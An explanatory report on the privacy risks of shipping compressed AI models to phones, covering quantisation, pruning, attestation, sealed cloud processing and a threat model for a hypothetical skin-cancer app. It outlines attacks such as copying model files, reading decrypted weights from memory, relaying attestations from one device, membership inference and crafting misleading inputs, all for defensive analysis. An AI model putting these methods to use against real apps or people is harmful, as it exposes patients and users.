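# Privacy risks of shipping compressed AI models to large numbers of unprotected devices

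## What a compressed model on a phone contains

An on-device model is a trained AI model that a phone, laptop or other device stores and runs itself, so the user's data need not be sent to a provider's server. Phones and browsers already use such models to take dictation, summarise text and detect scams. To fit a model onto ordinary hardware, companies first compress it, which makes it smaller and faster but somewhat less accurate, and then install it on millions of devices that they do not control. This poses a privacy risk to the people whose data trained the model, because the file may reveal something about them, and to the device's owner, because the model receives their private data.

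### Weights, structure and the file

A model is a fixed series of calculations that turns input numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or codes for pieces of text, into output numbers. The device multiplies and adds these numbers layer by layer. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The structure specifies how many layers there are, what operation each one performs, and which results feed into which, and anyone who has both the structure and the weights has the model.

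Training sets the weights. A program runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over millions or billions of examples. Each example changes the weights, and some leave traces that an outsider can detect, even though the finished file doesn't contain a list of the examples. For instance, a language model outputs a probability for every piece of text that could come next, and if it gives a particular passage an unusually high probability, that passage may have been in the training data.

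*SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences for AI on mobile devices by Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), lists the usual contents of the file that reaches the phone: the model's structure, its trained weights, the operations it uses, the shapes of its inputs and outputs, and extras such as labels, vocabularies or a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the model reads. The common formats are .tflite for LiteRT (Google's software for running models on devices), .mlmodel for Apple's Core ML, and .pte for ExecuTorch, which belongs to the PyTorch project. Google's *Gemma 4*, a guide to running the company's openly downloadable Gemma 4 models, uses another format, .litertlm.

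An app runs the model through a runtime, a software library that opens the file, reserves memory for the inputs, the outputs and the intermediate values between layers, and sends each operation to the main processor, the graphics chip or a dedicated AI chip. Huang and colleagues give the example of an app that looks for skin cancer. The user photographs a patch of skin, the app turns the photograph into an array of numbers, the model processes it on the phone, and the app shows a prediction of melanoma with a referral to a dermatologist. The photograph can stay on the phone because the model is there too, in a form the phone can compute with.

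Some model files come with the app and others are downloaded later. Chrome fetches its copy of Gemini Nano, Google's small model for devices, the first time a web page calls a feature that needs it, according to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025). The browser tests the graphics chip to choose between a larger variant (4 billion weights, for example) and a smaller one (2 billion). Some features, such as proofreading, also need an adapter, a small extra set of weights that specialises the base model for one task. Adapters deserve separate attention in a privacy review because a company may have trained one on a smaller and more sensitive dataset than the base model's. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* describes the copy its reporter found on a Mac, a file of more than 4 GB named weights.bin in a folder that macOS normally hides.

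### Four ways to make it smaller

A model's size in bytes is roughly its number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. Three billion weights take 6 GB at 16 bits, a common precision before compression, but 1.5 GB at 4 bits and 0.75 GB at 2 bits. Size can determine whether a model runs on a phone at all. Separate Concerns' *Mobile AI is different* (2026), a post by an engineer who works on such models, puts the memory an app can reliably use at about 2 GB on a phone with 8 GB, and warns that adoption collapses if the download is too large.

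Quantisation, the first method, cuts the bits per weight. With b bits a file can distinguish 2^b values. In the simplest scheme, the engineer's software lays that many evenly spaced levels between the smallest and the largest weight and rounds every weight to the nearest level. The gap between neighbouring levels is the quantisation step:

step = (max − min) / (2^b − 1)

For weights between −1 and 1, 8 bits give 256 evenly spaced levels, 2/255 or about 0.008 apart. Four bits give 16 levels, 2/15 or about 0.13 apart, and 2 bits give four. A weight of 0.5 is rounded to 0.498 at 8 bits, 0.467 at 4 bits and 0.333 at 2 bits. The rounding error is at most half the gap between levels, so a weight loses fine detail but keeps its rough size.

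A single outlier can make the levels too coarse for the other weights. If one weight is 10 and the rest lie between −1 and 1, the 4-bit step grows to 0.73, and all the other weights land on four levels. Software therefore usually divides the weights into small groups and gives each group its own scale, a number that sets the spacing of the levels. *Millie 2* (Krause, 2026), a project that runs a very large language model on a phone, uses groups of 128 for most of the weights. Engineers can also quantise the intermediate values, as Separate Concerns does for models where those take up a lot of memory.

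Quantisation methods differ in whether they use the training data again. Post-training quantisation rounds the weights of a finished model. The engineer may run a small sample of inputs through the model to choose good ranges for rounding, but does not retrain it on the original data. Quantisation-aware training simulates the rounding during training. The program computes outputs with rounded weights but adjusts the precise weights behind them, so the model learns to compensate for the rounding. This requires further passes over training data, typically the original data or part of it.

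Google offers official Gemma 4 files that went through quantisation-aware training and says they perform nearly identically to the high-precision versions. Apple also used this technique for the device models it announced in June 2026. Meta used both quantisation-aware training and a post-training method, SpinQuant, which rotates the numbers to suppress outliers, for its small Llama 3.2 models, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). A label such as "Llama 3.2, quantised" therefore doesn't show whether the file went through more training.

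Pruning removes the weights that matter least. An engineer can set individual weights to zero, often those already closest to zero, or cut out whole units or layers. Cutting whole parts shrinks the model directly, but zeros save space only if the file format skips them. Both methods reduce accuracy, so engineers usually fine-tune the model afterward, and the original training set is the natural data to use. Apple's largest device model uses a different kind of pruning, which the company calls Instruction-Following Pruning, in which the device selects a subset of the weights to suit each prompt. According to Apple, the full model stays in the phone's flash storage, so this kind of pruning removes nothing from the file.

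Weight clustering, which some developers call palettization, groups weights with similar values and replaces each weight with the number of its group. A small table holds the shared value for each group. With 16 groups, each group number takes 4 bits, so a layer of one million weights shrinks from 2 MB at 16 bits per weight to 0.5 MB, plus 32 bytes for the table. Unlike the levels of simple quantisation, the shared values need not be evenly spaced, so more of them can fall where most of the weights lie. Basic clustering works on the finished weights and needs no data, although an engineer may fine-tune the model afterwards.

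Distillation trains a new, smaller model (the student) to imitate the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The student usually learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities, which carry more information than the single best answer. Separate Concerns describes distilling individual blocks of a model, and sometimes a whole model into one with a new structure that suits phones better. The training inputs may be the original records, public data, or text that the teacher generated. If they are the original records, the student trains on the same people's data as the teacher did, whereas with other inputs that data can influence the student only through the teacher's outputs.

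Post-training quantisation and basic clustering do not reuse the original training data. Quantisation-aware training, pruning with fine-tuning, and distillation on the original records do, and a privacy test on the uncompressed model does not cover that further training. Companies also combine these methods, so a reviewer needs to know every step, in order, and the data used in each.

### What phones run in late 2026

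By April 2026, Gemini Nano was available on more than 140 million Android devices, according to *Gemma 4* (McCullough, 2026), a post on Google's blog for Android developers. The next generation, Gemini Nano 4, builds on Gemma 4. At the end of August, Google listed only seven phones that supported it, according to *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?* (Android Authority, 2026). Most of the 140 million devices therefore presumably still had an earlier version.

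The two smallest Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B, are named for their "effective" weights, a count that leaves out embeddings. Google counts 2.3 billion effective weights in E2B and 5.1 billion with embeddings, which are large tables that turn each piece of text into numbers. The device looks up only the rows it needs, but anyone who copies the file gets the full tables, so the total count is the relevant one for privacy. The 2.58 GB file works out at about 4 bits for each of the 5.1 billion weights. Google puts the memory needed to load E2B at 11.4 GB in 16-bit form and 1.1 GB in its mobile version, which stores some layers at 2 bits.

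Phones can now run larger models, again by keeping most weights idle. A mixture-of-experts model divides its weights into many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that flagship phones supported models with about 4 billion weights at 4 bits each by 2026. Qualcomm has since said that its newest phone chips can run mixture-of-experts models with up to 30 billion weights (Android Authority, *Qualcomm's next Snapdragon flagship chip wants your AI agents to stay on-device*, 2026). A Russian news report on the launch cautions that hardware support does not guarantee the feature on every phone with the chip (Antipov, *ИИ на 30 млрд параметров теперь помещается в смартфоне*, 2026).

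Krause's Millie 2, the current extreme, runs on an iPhone 18 Pro with 12 GB of memory. It reads experts (parts of the model) from storage as needed and produces 14.1 tokens (pieces of text) per second. This is a research demonstration, and few people will give up 56 GB of storage for a model, but it suggests that memory no longer strictly limits what a company could ship.

| Model | Total weights | Weights in use at a time | File size | Source |
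|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5.1 billion | 2.3 billion "effective" | 2.58 GB | Google |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 billion | 4.5 billion "effective" | 3.65 GB | Google |
| Apple AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | all | not given | Apple |
| Apple AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion | 1 to 4 billion | not given | Apple |
| Millie 2 | 177 billion | about 6.7 billion | 56.3 GB | Krause |

### Who can see what, and what is at stake

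An outsider's access to these models determines what they can learn from them. With black-box access, a person can only send inputs and see outputs, as users of a chatbot on a company's server do. With white-box access, a person can also read the weights and the intermediate values. They can calculate, for example, how much training on a given record would change each weight, which a chatbot's users cannot do. White-box access includes black-box access, because anyone with a working copy of the model can run it. If the model is compressed, they see only the compressed weights, unless the company also publishes the originals. How much compression hides about the training data has to be measured.

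The skin cancer app puts three things at risk. One is the privacy of the people in the training data. Such a model would have learned from photographs of patients, who may never have heard of the app. Leaving out customers' data reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Apple says it does not train its models on users' private personal data or interactions, but its sources include publicly available information, which contains many details about people.

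The user's privacy is also at stake. Running the model locally helps by keeping the photograph on the phone, but the phone then has to protect it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexServe*, a design for running language models securely on phones, note that these models process chat histories and screen contents. An attacker who takes over the core of the operating system could read such data while the model runs, unless the phone isolates it in hardware.

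Wu and colleagues note that a language model often costs millions of dollars to train, so companies have a commercial reason to keep the model file secret. Secrecy also affects the patients in the training data, because it limits outsiders to black-box access to what the model learned about them. Once someone copies the file and shares it, anyone can have white-box access, and the patients have no say in this. The weights of an openly downloadable model such as Gemma 4 are already public, so the privacy of the people in its training data depends entirely on what those weights contain.

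## What control is lost when the model leaves the server

On a server, every request to a model passes through software the company runs, which can check who is asking, count and record the requests, and trim the answers. An app on a phone can imitate some of these checks, for instance with a login screen or a daily limit, but the model file works without them, so anyone who copies the file out of the app can avoid them. Researchers copied model files out of apps in several studies that Huang and colleagues survey.

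### Six server controls and what becomes of them

User accounts tie requests to a customer. They help most against attacks that need many requests, such as membership inference on a long list of people, where the attacker tests whether each person's record was in the training data. The company can limit the requests from each account, close one that behaves suspiciously and sometimes trace its owner. An attacker can open several accounts, so these measures make an attack harder but don't prevent it. When the model ships to devices, the company can use accounts to control who downloads it, but not what they do with the file.

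Query limits slow down attackers who try to copy a model by sending it many inputs, recording the outputs and training an imitation on them. They also hinder attempts to make a language model repeat its training text, because the attacker typically generates a great deal of output and searches it for memorised passages. At 1,000 queries a day, a million queries take almost three years. An attacker with a copy of an image classifier that needs 50 milliseconds per picture can run a million queries in about 14 hours, or less with many faster machines. Someone who has the file also doesn't need to extract the model through its outputs.

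Server logs let the company notice an attack in progress, such as one account submitting the same photograph hundreds of times with tiny changes. They also help it work out afterwards what an attacker may have learned. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces entries from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, warns that attackers may copy a model to prepare attacks offline, where they are hard to detect. An app can send usage reports to the company when it has a connection, but an attacker's copy will send none. The reports would mostly describe honest users, whose privacy was a reason for running the model on the device.

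A server can make membership inference harder by returning only the predicted label and withholding the probabilities that a classifier computes for every possible label. These probabilities can reveal training data because a classifier tends to be more confident about examples it saw in training. If the skin cancer model gives one photograph a 99.8% probability of melanoma and similar photographs about 90%, the first may have come from the training set. An attacker who sees only the label can still alter the photograph little by little to see how much change it takes to change the label, since training examples often withstand more. That requires many queries, so withholding probabilities works best together with a query limit. On a phone, the app may show only the label, but the model still computes the probabilities in the phone's memory. An engineer can add a final step to the model that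 discards them, but an attacker with the file can remove that step.

A company that runs a language model on its own server can patch it as soon as someone finds a leak, which limits the damage. If the model turns out to reproduce a patient's telephone number, the company can filter the number out the same day and replace the model later, and every user gets the change at once. When the model runs on phones, each phone gets the change only when it next connects and updates. Some phones will never update, and an attacker can keep the old version.

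As a last resort, a company can switch off a model on its server, which ends every attack that needs further queries. When the model is on users' devices, the company can tell its app to stop opening it, but each phone must come online to receive the instruction. The company cannot recall copies that people have already taken out of the app.

### What app and device checks can restore

A company regains some control whenever a phone has to contact its server, for example to download the model. In guidance on AI that runs on customers' own equipment, Microsoft (2026) asks what evidence a provider has that the software there can be trusted before releasing weights, keys or data to it. One source of evidence is attestation, a signed statement about the device or app that the company's server can check. The statement is usually backed by a key in the device's hardware.

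With Apple's App Attest, an app creates a cryptographic key in the Secure Enclave, the iPhone's separate security processor, and Apple vouches for the key. The developer's server verifies Apple's statement and stores the public half. The app can sign later requests with the private half, which stays on the device. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* suggests asking for such a signature when a user requests premium content, and a company could do the same for a model file. Apple extended the service to Macs running macOS 27 in 2026, according to its *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026).

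Google's Play Integrity returns a verdict on the app and the device, which the company's server uses to decide how to respond. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* describes three levels for current phones:

- The basic verdict indicates a physical Android device. Its owner may have rooted it, which means taking full control of the operating system.
- The device verdict indicates a certified device with a locked bootloader, the program that starts the operating system.
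- The strong verdict also requires a security update within the past year. Google added this condition in May 2025 and estimated that it would reduce strong verdicts by about 14.5% on average.

A company that ships a sensitive model should probably require the strong verdict, even though this excludes people whose phones no longer get updates. By default, an app can make 10,000 requests a day across all its installations, according to Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*. Checking ten million devices once each would therefore take 1,000 days, so the company would need to ask Google for a higher limit before launch.

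Neither company presents its service as a complete defence. According to Apple's *DeviceCheck*, App Attest "can't definitively pinpoint a device with a compromised operating system". Attackers can also set up one device to produce attestations from a genuine copy of the app, then pass them to illegitimate copies elsewhere, as an Apple engineer explained in a reply to Lou in *How can a compromised device pass attestations*, a question on the company's developer forum. Google describes the same method and offers a count of recent requests from each device to help detect it. Apple's equivalent, explained in *Assessing fraud risk*, is an approximate count of the keys a device has had attested over 30 days. That count can also rise for innocent reasons, such as reinstalling the app.

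GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* recommends Android's hardware attestation over Play Integrity. The hardware signs details such as the patch level, so even an attacker who takes over the system after it starts cannot easily fake them. GrapheneOS has a stake in this because it makes an alternative Android system and wants apps to accept it, but the technical point seems sound.

Better attestation would not stop a patient thief, who can buy a genuine phone, install the genuine app, pass every check and receive the model, then try to break the phone's defences for as long as they like. Attestation verifies the device's state only at the time of the check. A company could require a new check each time the model runs, but the feature would then stop working offline, and a copied model would run without the check anyway. Attestation helps keep the file off phones with known weaknesses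 and makes bulk downloads by fake apps harder, but it cannot replace the server's control over queries.

### One device for the model, many for the users

An attacker needs only one copy of the model and can take it from whichever device is easiest to break into, perhaps an old phone that has a published flaw but still receives the model. Good protection on newer phones does not prevent this. Dropping support for the weakest devices, or running the model on a server for them, can therefore protect the model more than strengthening the other devices.

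Reading users' private data is different, because each user's data is on their own device. Suppose that attackers have a probability p of breaking into any one device over the life of the product, and that break-ins are independent. If there are N devices, the probability that at least one is broken is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

The expected number of broken devices is N × p. With p at one in a million, the figures are:

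| Devices | Chance of at least one break | Expected number of users exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 10 |
| 140 million | almost exactly 100% | 140 |

With 10 million devices, someone will almost certainly break into at least one. If the attacker gets the model file, the model is no longer secret, and the people in its training data lose whatever protection that secrecy gave them. Yet only about ten of the 10 million users would have their own data exposed. That is serious for those ten, but a break-in at a central server could expose a large share of all users at once.

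Phones of the same type run the same software, so one flaw can expose them all, contrary to the formula's assumption that devices are compromised independently. In the extreme case, there is a one-in-a-million chance that a single flaw exposes all 10 million devices, and otherwise nothing happens. The expected number of victims is still ten, but the actual number is either zero or 10 million. A reviewer should ask whether an attack requires having each phone in hand or could spread through a malicious app, a web page or a corrupted update. The formula also underestimates the risk of model theft, because it treats all devices as equally hard to break, while an attacker will pick an easy one.

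### The case for keeping the model on the device

The best argument for on-device processing is that users' inputs are never collected in one place. On an ordinary server, encryption protects a prompt in transit and on disk, but Kerner (2026) notes in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the prompt is readable in memory while the model processes it. An intruder or an employee with enough access could read it there, and any copy the company stores is open to misuse for longer.

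In *LLM in the Middle*, a survey of threats to systems built on language models, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) describe how a software flaw in ChatGPT leaked active users' names, email addresses and payment details. A local feature that needs no account would never have collected them. Barczentewicz, in *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, warns that litigation such as the New York Times case against OpenAI could also expose intimate fragments of millions of people's conversations, but a company cannot hand over conversations it never received.

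Barczentewicz also describes a less visible harm of collecting data. Someone who doesn't feel safe asking an AI system about a worrying symptom may not ask at all. A user of the skin cancer app, for example, might photograph a mole if the picture stays on the phone but put it off if it goes to a company.

Sceptics of AI in private messaging also prefer local processing. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) call AI features "less concerning" when the device does all the computing. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg considers local processing the baseline for anyone who really wants AI in their chats.

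Local models also work without a connection, which matters in a rural clinic or on an aeroplane, and they avoid the delay of sending data to a server. Reviewers can test whether a feature's model needs a server by using the feature in flight mode. Even if it works, the app may upload a photograph or the result later, so reviewers should also watch the app's network traffic after the connection returns.

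The phone still has to protect the inputs. In October 2026, Google announced AISeal, a system meant to protect them even if an attacker takes over the operating system (ケータイ Watch, *グーグル、Android新AI保護「AISeal」発表 OS乗っ取り時もデータ保護*, 2026).

### Cloud processing in sealed hardware

Some companies now offer a third option, running the model on a server that its own operator is not supposed to be able to inspect. The server processes data inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from the main operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* explains that this separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it. Before sending anything, the user's device checks signed evidence of what software the server is running.

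In *confidential processing*, jer and extro (2026) describe how their journal app checks a remote machine before sending it any content. Users can run the app's model on their own computer or, if the computer is too old, on sealed hardware rented from Microsoft. Before sending content there, the app verifies AMD's signature on the processor's report, a record of the software the machine started with, and separate evidence from the NVIDIA graphics chip. The values it expects are built into its open-source code. If any check fails, the app sends nothing.

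Apple's Private Cloud Compute does this on a much larger scale. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements, which in plain terms are:

- The server keeps no user data after answering.
- Technical measures enforce the privacy promises.
- No administrator has special access to a running server.
- An attacker cannot single out one user's requests.
- Outside researchers can verify the software.

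In 2026 Apple extended the system from its own data centres to Google's. Apple says it keeps complete control of the software there and that its devices will trust only software it has approved.

SiliconANGLE's *Google details cloud-based Private AI Compute system for securing Pixel data* (2025) reports that Pixel phones use Google's Private AI Compute when a model is too large to run on them, for example to summarise recordings in more languages. Google keeps several controls over these models that it would lose if they ran on the phone. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a separate server that authenticates the device, applies usage limits and issues an anonymous token. The phone sends the token with its request, so the user's identity is not sent with the data. Google can also update the software centrally, and the weights stay in its data centres.

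Logs are the main control a company gives up when it uses a sealed cloud. If it cannot read the queries, it cannot recognise membership inference from their content. Google limits itself to anonymous statistics. Verification can also slow patching. For example, jer and extro cannot change what their app accepts from the server without shipping a new release to everyone.

Sealed hardware also has flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several vulnerabilities that undermined the privacy of WhatsApp's sealed AI service, all of which Meta has patched. The Hacker News (2025) reports that another security firm, NCC Group, found a timing leak in Private AI Compute that could reveal who a user was under certain conditions. Google rated the risk low because traffic from many users makes the signal hard to read. dkg makes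 a more basic objection, that the promises rest on "shaky foundations" when the possible attacker is a company as powerful as the one running the service.

The audits removed real flaws, and these findings don't show that sealed clouds are useless. But a serious flaw in a shared service could affect many users at once, a risk that on-device processing avoids. Deleting data after each session limits the harm, but Google is about to relax that rule. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announces a store of personal context that persists between sessions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory*, reports that only users' devices will hold the encryption keys. The encrypted data will again sit in one company's data centres.

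### Choosing between the three

| | On the device | Ordinary server | Sealed cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can obtain the weights | Anyone who breaks one device | The provider, or an intruder on its systems | The provider, or an intruder on its systems |
| Who can read users' inputs | An attacker who breaks that user's device | The provider, or an intruder on its systems | No one but the user, if the design holds |
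| Query limits | None on a copied file | Yes | Yes |
| Logs of individual queries | None from a copied file | Yes | Little or nothing |
| Patching | When each device updates | Immediate | Central, but the app may need an update too |
| Works offline | Yes | No | No |

The choice between running a model on the device and running it on a server depends mainly on whether the data of its users or of the people in its training set is more sensitive. On-device processing is best when the inputs are private and tests show that the weights reveal little about the people in the training data. For example, a model that sorts a user's photographs is a good candidate if it was trained on licensed pictures of landscapes and furniture.

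An ordinary server suits a model with sensitive training data and non-sensitive inputs. For example, a model that predicts how many beds a hospital will need next week may have been trained on patient records, but its inputs could be simple totals. The company running it benefits from full logs and strict query limits, and sealed hardware would add cost for little gain.

A sealed cloud makes most sense when the inputs and the weights are both sensitive, or when the inputs are private and the model is too large for the device. It suits the skin cancer app unless testing shows that the app's weights are safe to release, or its users need it where there is no connection. Cost doesn't have to rule this out for a small company, since jer and extro rent their hardware and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells sealed processing to businesses. Outside developers can also use Apple's Private Cloud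 Compute for free under conditions that include having fewer than 2 million downloads, according to *Private Cloud Computeとは* (AIUU, 2026). However, this gives them access only to Apple's models and doesn't let them host their own.

Companies can also split the work between the device and a server. Apple's rebuilt Siri handles simple tasks on the device and sends harder ones to the cloud (The Next Web, 2026). The skin cancer app could use a small local model to check that a photograph is sharp and well lit, then send it to a sealed server for diagnosis. This protects the patients in the training data only if every component that learned from their photographs, including any adapter, stays on the server.

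## Writing the threat model

A threat model is a written list of what a company wants to protect, who might attack it, what access each attacker has, and what each could learn or change. For an on-device model, it mainly helps the company decide what to test before release. A team without one may spend months encrypting the model file and never check whether the weights reveal anything about a patient in the training data.

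The skin cancer app can serve as an example. Suppose that a company trains a skin-lesion classifier on photographs of hospital patients and ships it to 10 million phones in three compressed versions:

- Version A, for recent phones, has 8-bit weights. The company made it by post-training quantisation, without further training.
- Version B, for phones with less memory, has 4-bit weights and went through quantisation-aware training on the hospital photographs.
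- Version C, for the oldest phones, is a pruned model that the company then fine-tuned on the same photographs.

Each phone receives one version, but an attacker can collect all three by buying three phones.

### What needs protecting

The patients' privacy belongs at the top of the list, because the patients cannot protect themselves by uninstalling the app. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes several kinds of attack on the privacy of training data. In this example they would work as follows:

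- Membership inference would show that the subject of a particular photograph was a patient at one of the hospitals.
- Attribute inference would fill in a missing detail of a patient's record, such as the diagnosis.
- Reconstruction would recreate the content of a photograph, perhaps including a tattoo or a birthmark.
- Property inference would reveal something about the patients as a group, such as how many had melanoma.

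An attacker needs the photograph, or something very close to it, to carry out membership inference. An insurer with a picture from a claim could try it, but a stranger with only a name could not. What the insurer learns depends on how the hospitals chose their photographs. If they supplied photographs of every lesion they examined, membership reveals that the patient visited a skin clinic. If the only hospital in the patient's region supplied only photographs of confirmed melanomas, membership may reveal a cancer diagnosis. The threat model should record where the training data came from and how the company selected it.

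The users' photographs and results also need protection, as do the intermediate values the model computes from each photograph. Even having the app on a phone suggests that the owner is worried about a mole.

The list also includes the weights of all three versions, because they have commercial value and an attacker could use them to learn about the patients. The last asset is the accuracy of the results, since a false "benign" could delay treatment.

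A company that uses an existing list of attacks should check that the list covers all of these. The survey by Huang and colleagues is a good guide to attacks on mobile AI, but none of its five attack categories concerns the people in the training data, so a team that copied its list would leave out the patients.

### Three kinds of access

Huang and colleagues sort attackers by where they intervene. An input-level attacker controls what goes into the model, for example by altering a photograph, without changing the model or the phone. A model-level attacker has access to the model file and can copy, study or modify it. An execution-level attacker observes or interferes with the model while it runs, for example by reading the phone's memory after the app has loaded the weights.

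They judge that the model-level attacker is often the most practical of these, because the company delivers the file to a phone the attacker controls. Controlling someone else's inputs is much harder, since users normally take their own photographs. Watching the model run is easy for attackers on their own phone, set up for the purpose, but much harder on a victim's phone or when hardware isolates the model.

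This seems right, so a threat model has to specify whose phone the attacker is using. For example, an encrypted model's weights are still readable in memory while it runs, as described in *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a design for protecting language models on phones. Attackers who find an encrypted model file on their own phone can therefore open the app and read the weights from memory once they are decrypted. To read a stranger's photograph from memory, they would first have to break into the stranger's phone.

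A company that ships a model to 10 million phones should not dismiss an attack because it requires the weights, since white-box access is the ordinary case for such a model. General guidance on AI security often assumes that the model is on a server. NIST gives advice that is sensible for a chatbot when it says that white-box attacks rest on "very strong assumptions" and calls black-box attacks the most practical, because they need only the normal user interface.

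The labels can also mislead because sources define them differently. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the training data as well as the model, so someone who has only the model file counts as "gray-box". MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, uses "white-box" for complete knowledge of the model's structure, weights and classes, and doesn't mention the training data. It is safer to list exactly what the attacker has, such as "the weights of version B, unlimited queries, and 500 photographs from the same kind of clinic".

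### Five attackers and one app

The table applies these distinctions to the skin-lesion app. It assumes that the company has done nothing special to protect the model.

| Attacker | Access | What they could learn about patients | What they could learn about users | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious user | Own phone: the file, the running model, unlimited queries | Whatever the weights reveal | Nothing about other users | Everyone in the training data |
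| Competitor | The same, with more phones, money and expertise | Whatever the weights reveal | Nothing about other users | Everyone in the training data, and the company |
| Malicious app | A victim's phone, within the limits that the operating system sets for apps | Little, unless it finds a flaw in those limits | Photographs that the user lets it see | People who install it |
| Malware with full system rights | A victim's phone: all files and memory | Whatever the weights reveal | Photographs, results and intermediate values, as the app produces them | Owners of infected phones |
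| Holder of a seized or stolen phone | One phone, perhaps locked, with plenty of time | Whatever the weights reveal, if they can unlock it | Stored photographs and past results | The owner of that phone |

The curious user and the competitor have the same access and differ mainly in resources and motive. The competitor probably wants an accurate classifier without paying for the research, and may have no interest in any patient. But a harmless motive does little to protect patients, because if a hobbyist copies the file to see how it works and posts it online, an insurer or a stalker can use it too. With 10 million phones in circulation, the company should assume that someone will obtain each version of the file.

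A malicious app is a limited attacker because Android and iOS keep each app's private files from other apps. Unless it exploits a flaw, it can read only what the user has allowed it to see, which may include the photo library. If the skin cancer app saves its pictures there, every app with permission to read photographs can read them. The company can close this gap by keeping the pictures in the app's private storage and deleting them after the prediction.

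Malware with full system rights is the most serious threat to users, because it can read everything the app reads, when the app reads it. It adds almost nothing to the threat to patients, because the attacker could have copied the same weights from a phone bought in a shop.

The holder of a seized or stolen phone might be a thief, a police force or an abusive partner. What they can read depends on whether the phone was off, locked or unlocked when they took it, and on how much the app keeps, which could be two years of dated mole photographs or nothing. If the attacker installs spyware and gives the phone back, the malware row applies from then on.

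The patients and the users therefore need separate protection. Deleting photographs after each prediction doesn't protect the patients, and training the model to reveal less about the patients doesn't protect a user whose device has malware.

### From the table to tests

A row in a table is too vague to test. The company should turn each important row into a sentence that someone could show to be true or false, such as:

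- Someone with the weights of version B and a patient's photograph cannot reliably tell whether the photograph was in the training data.
- Someone who steals a locked phone cannot read earlier results.
- An app with permission to read the photo library cannot see any picture taken in the skin cancer app.

"Reliably" then needs a number, and the first sentence needs a separate test for each version, because the company made them differently.

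Moia and colleagues look for missing threats with STRIDE, a checklist named after six kinds of attack: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Most of the table above concerns information disclosure. The other categories would add threats such as a counterfeit copy of the app (spoofing), an altered model (tampering) and inputs that drain the battery (denial of service). In their version, repudiation covers misuse that nobody can trace because there are no records, which includes almost any attack on a copied file.

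A threat model should also state what it trusts and what it leaves out. Wang and colleagues, for example, assume that an attacker has taken over the phone's ordinary operating system and wants the weights. They trust the processor's isolation hardware, a small protected operating system, and the software that runs the model inside it. They exclude physical attacks on the memory, side channels (clues such as timing or power use), and attacks that only stop the model from working.

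Such exclusions are legitimate, but they also apply to any company that adopts the defence. A police laboratory might be able to attack the memory chips directly, so this design guarantees no protection against the best-equipped attacker, in the table's last row. The design is also meant to keep the model secret, so the company would have to check separately whether the user's photograph is safe on its way from the camera to the protected part of the phone.

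### A lower score for phones

Moia and colleagues seem to offer a counterargument to all this. They score threats with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way of rating software flaws from 0 to 10. One threat gets 6.4 when a language model runs in the cloud but 5.0 when it runs on the user's device. They explain that an attacker would need physical access to the device but can reach a server from anywhere.

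The threat is "Impersonating the User", which means sending requests to the model while posing as its legitimate user, for example to obtain private information. The reasoning is mostly sound for this threat. A thief has to get hold of a particular person's phone, whereas someone who steals a password can log in to a cloud service from another country. The survey's table also lists malware as a route, so physical access isn't necessary. But getting malware onto a chosen person's phone takes effort, so a somewhat lower score is reasonable.

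The argument does not apply to copying the model, because attackers who use their own phone already have physical access and don't need a victim's phone. Moia and colleagues do not claim that it applies. They call reverse engineering the first major threat to models on devices, partly because it allows unlimited queries.

Their scores for reverse engineering nevertheless treat physical access as an obstacle. The general entry has a CVSS score of 4.0, a medium rating, which assumes a complex attack that requires physical access. The CVSS formula multiplies the ease of an attack by 0.2 for physical access, 0.55 for local access and 0.85 for network access. Changing "physical" to "local" raises the score from 4.0 to 4.7. If anyone can download the app from a store and open the model file with common tools, a reviewer could defend "network", low complexity and no special privileges, which gives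 7.5, a high rating. The survey's second method, the OWASP Risk Rating, already rates the same threat as high.

Moia and colleagues say that their scores involve judgement and are meant as references, not exact measurements, so a company should recalculate them for its own product. For example, the survey gives membership inference a low rating of 3.1, on the assumption that little confidential information leaks. That is too low for a model trained on cancer patients' data, though it may suit a chatbot trained on public web pages. The basic CVSS score also leaves out the number of people affected, so a flaw that exposes one user can get the same score as one that exposes every patient. For the skin-lesion app, the table of attackers is a better guide to priorities than any single score.

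### What a copied model lets attackers change

A copied model also helps attackers make the app give wrong answers. They can change an image in ways that a person would hardly notice but that alter the prediction. The weights let them calculate which pixel changes will have the most effect, instead of having to find out by sending many queries.

The Smart App Attack, carried out on an earlier generation of apps, shows how little protection an app gets from being one of many. Developers often start from a public model and adapt it to their own task. The attackers identified the public model behind an app, built a close imitation of the app's version, and used it to craft misleading inputs. According to Huang and colleagues, this worked on 38 of 53 real Android apps, or 72%. All 53 had adapted another model in this way, so the figure doesn't apply to apps in general. It is also too old to indicate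 much about how today's apps would fare.

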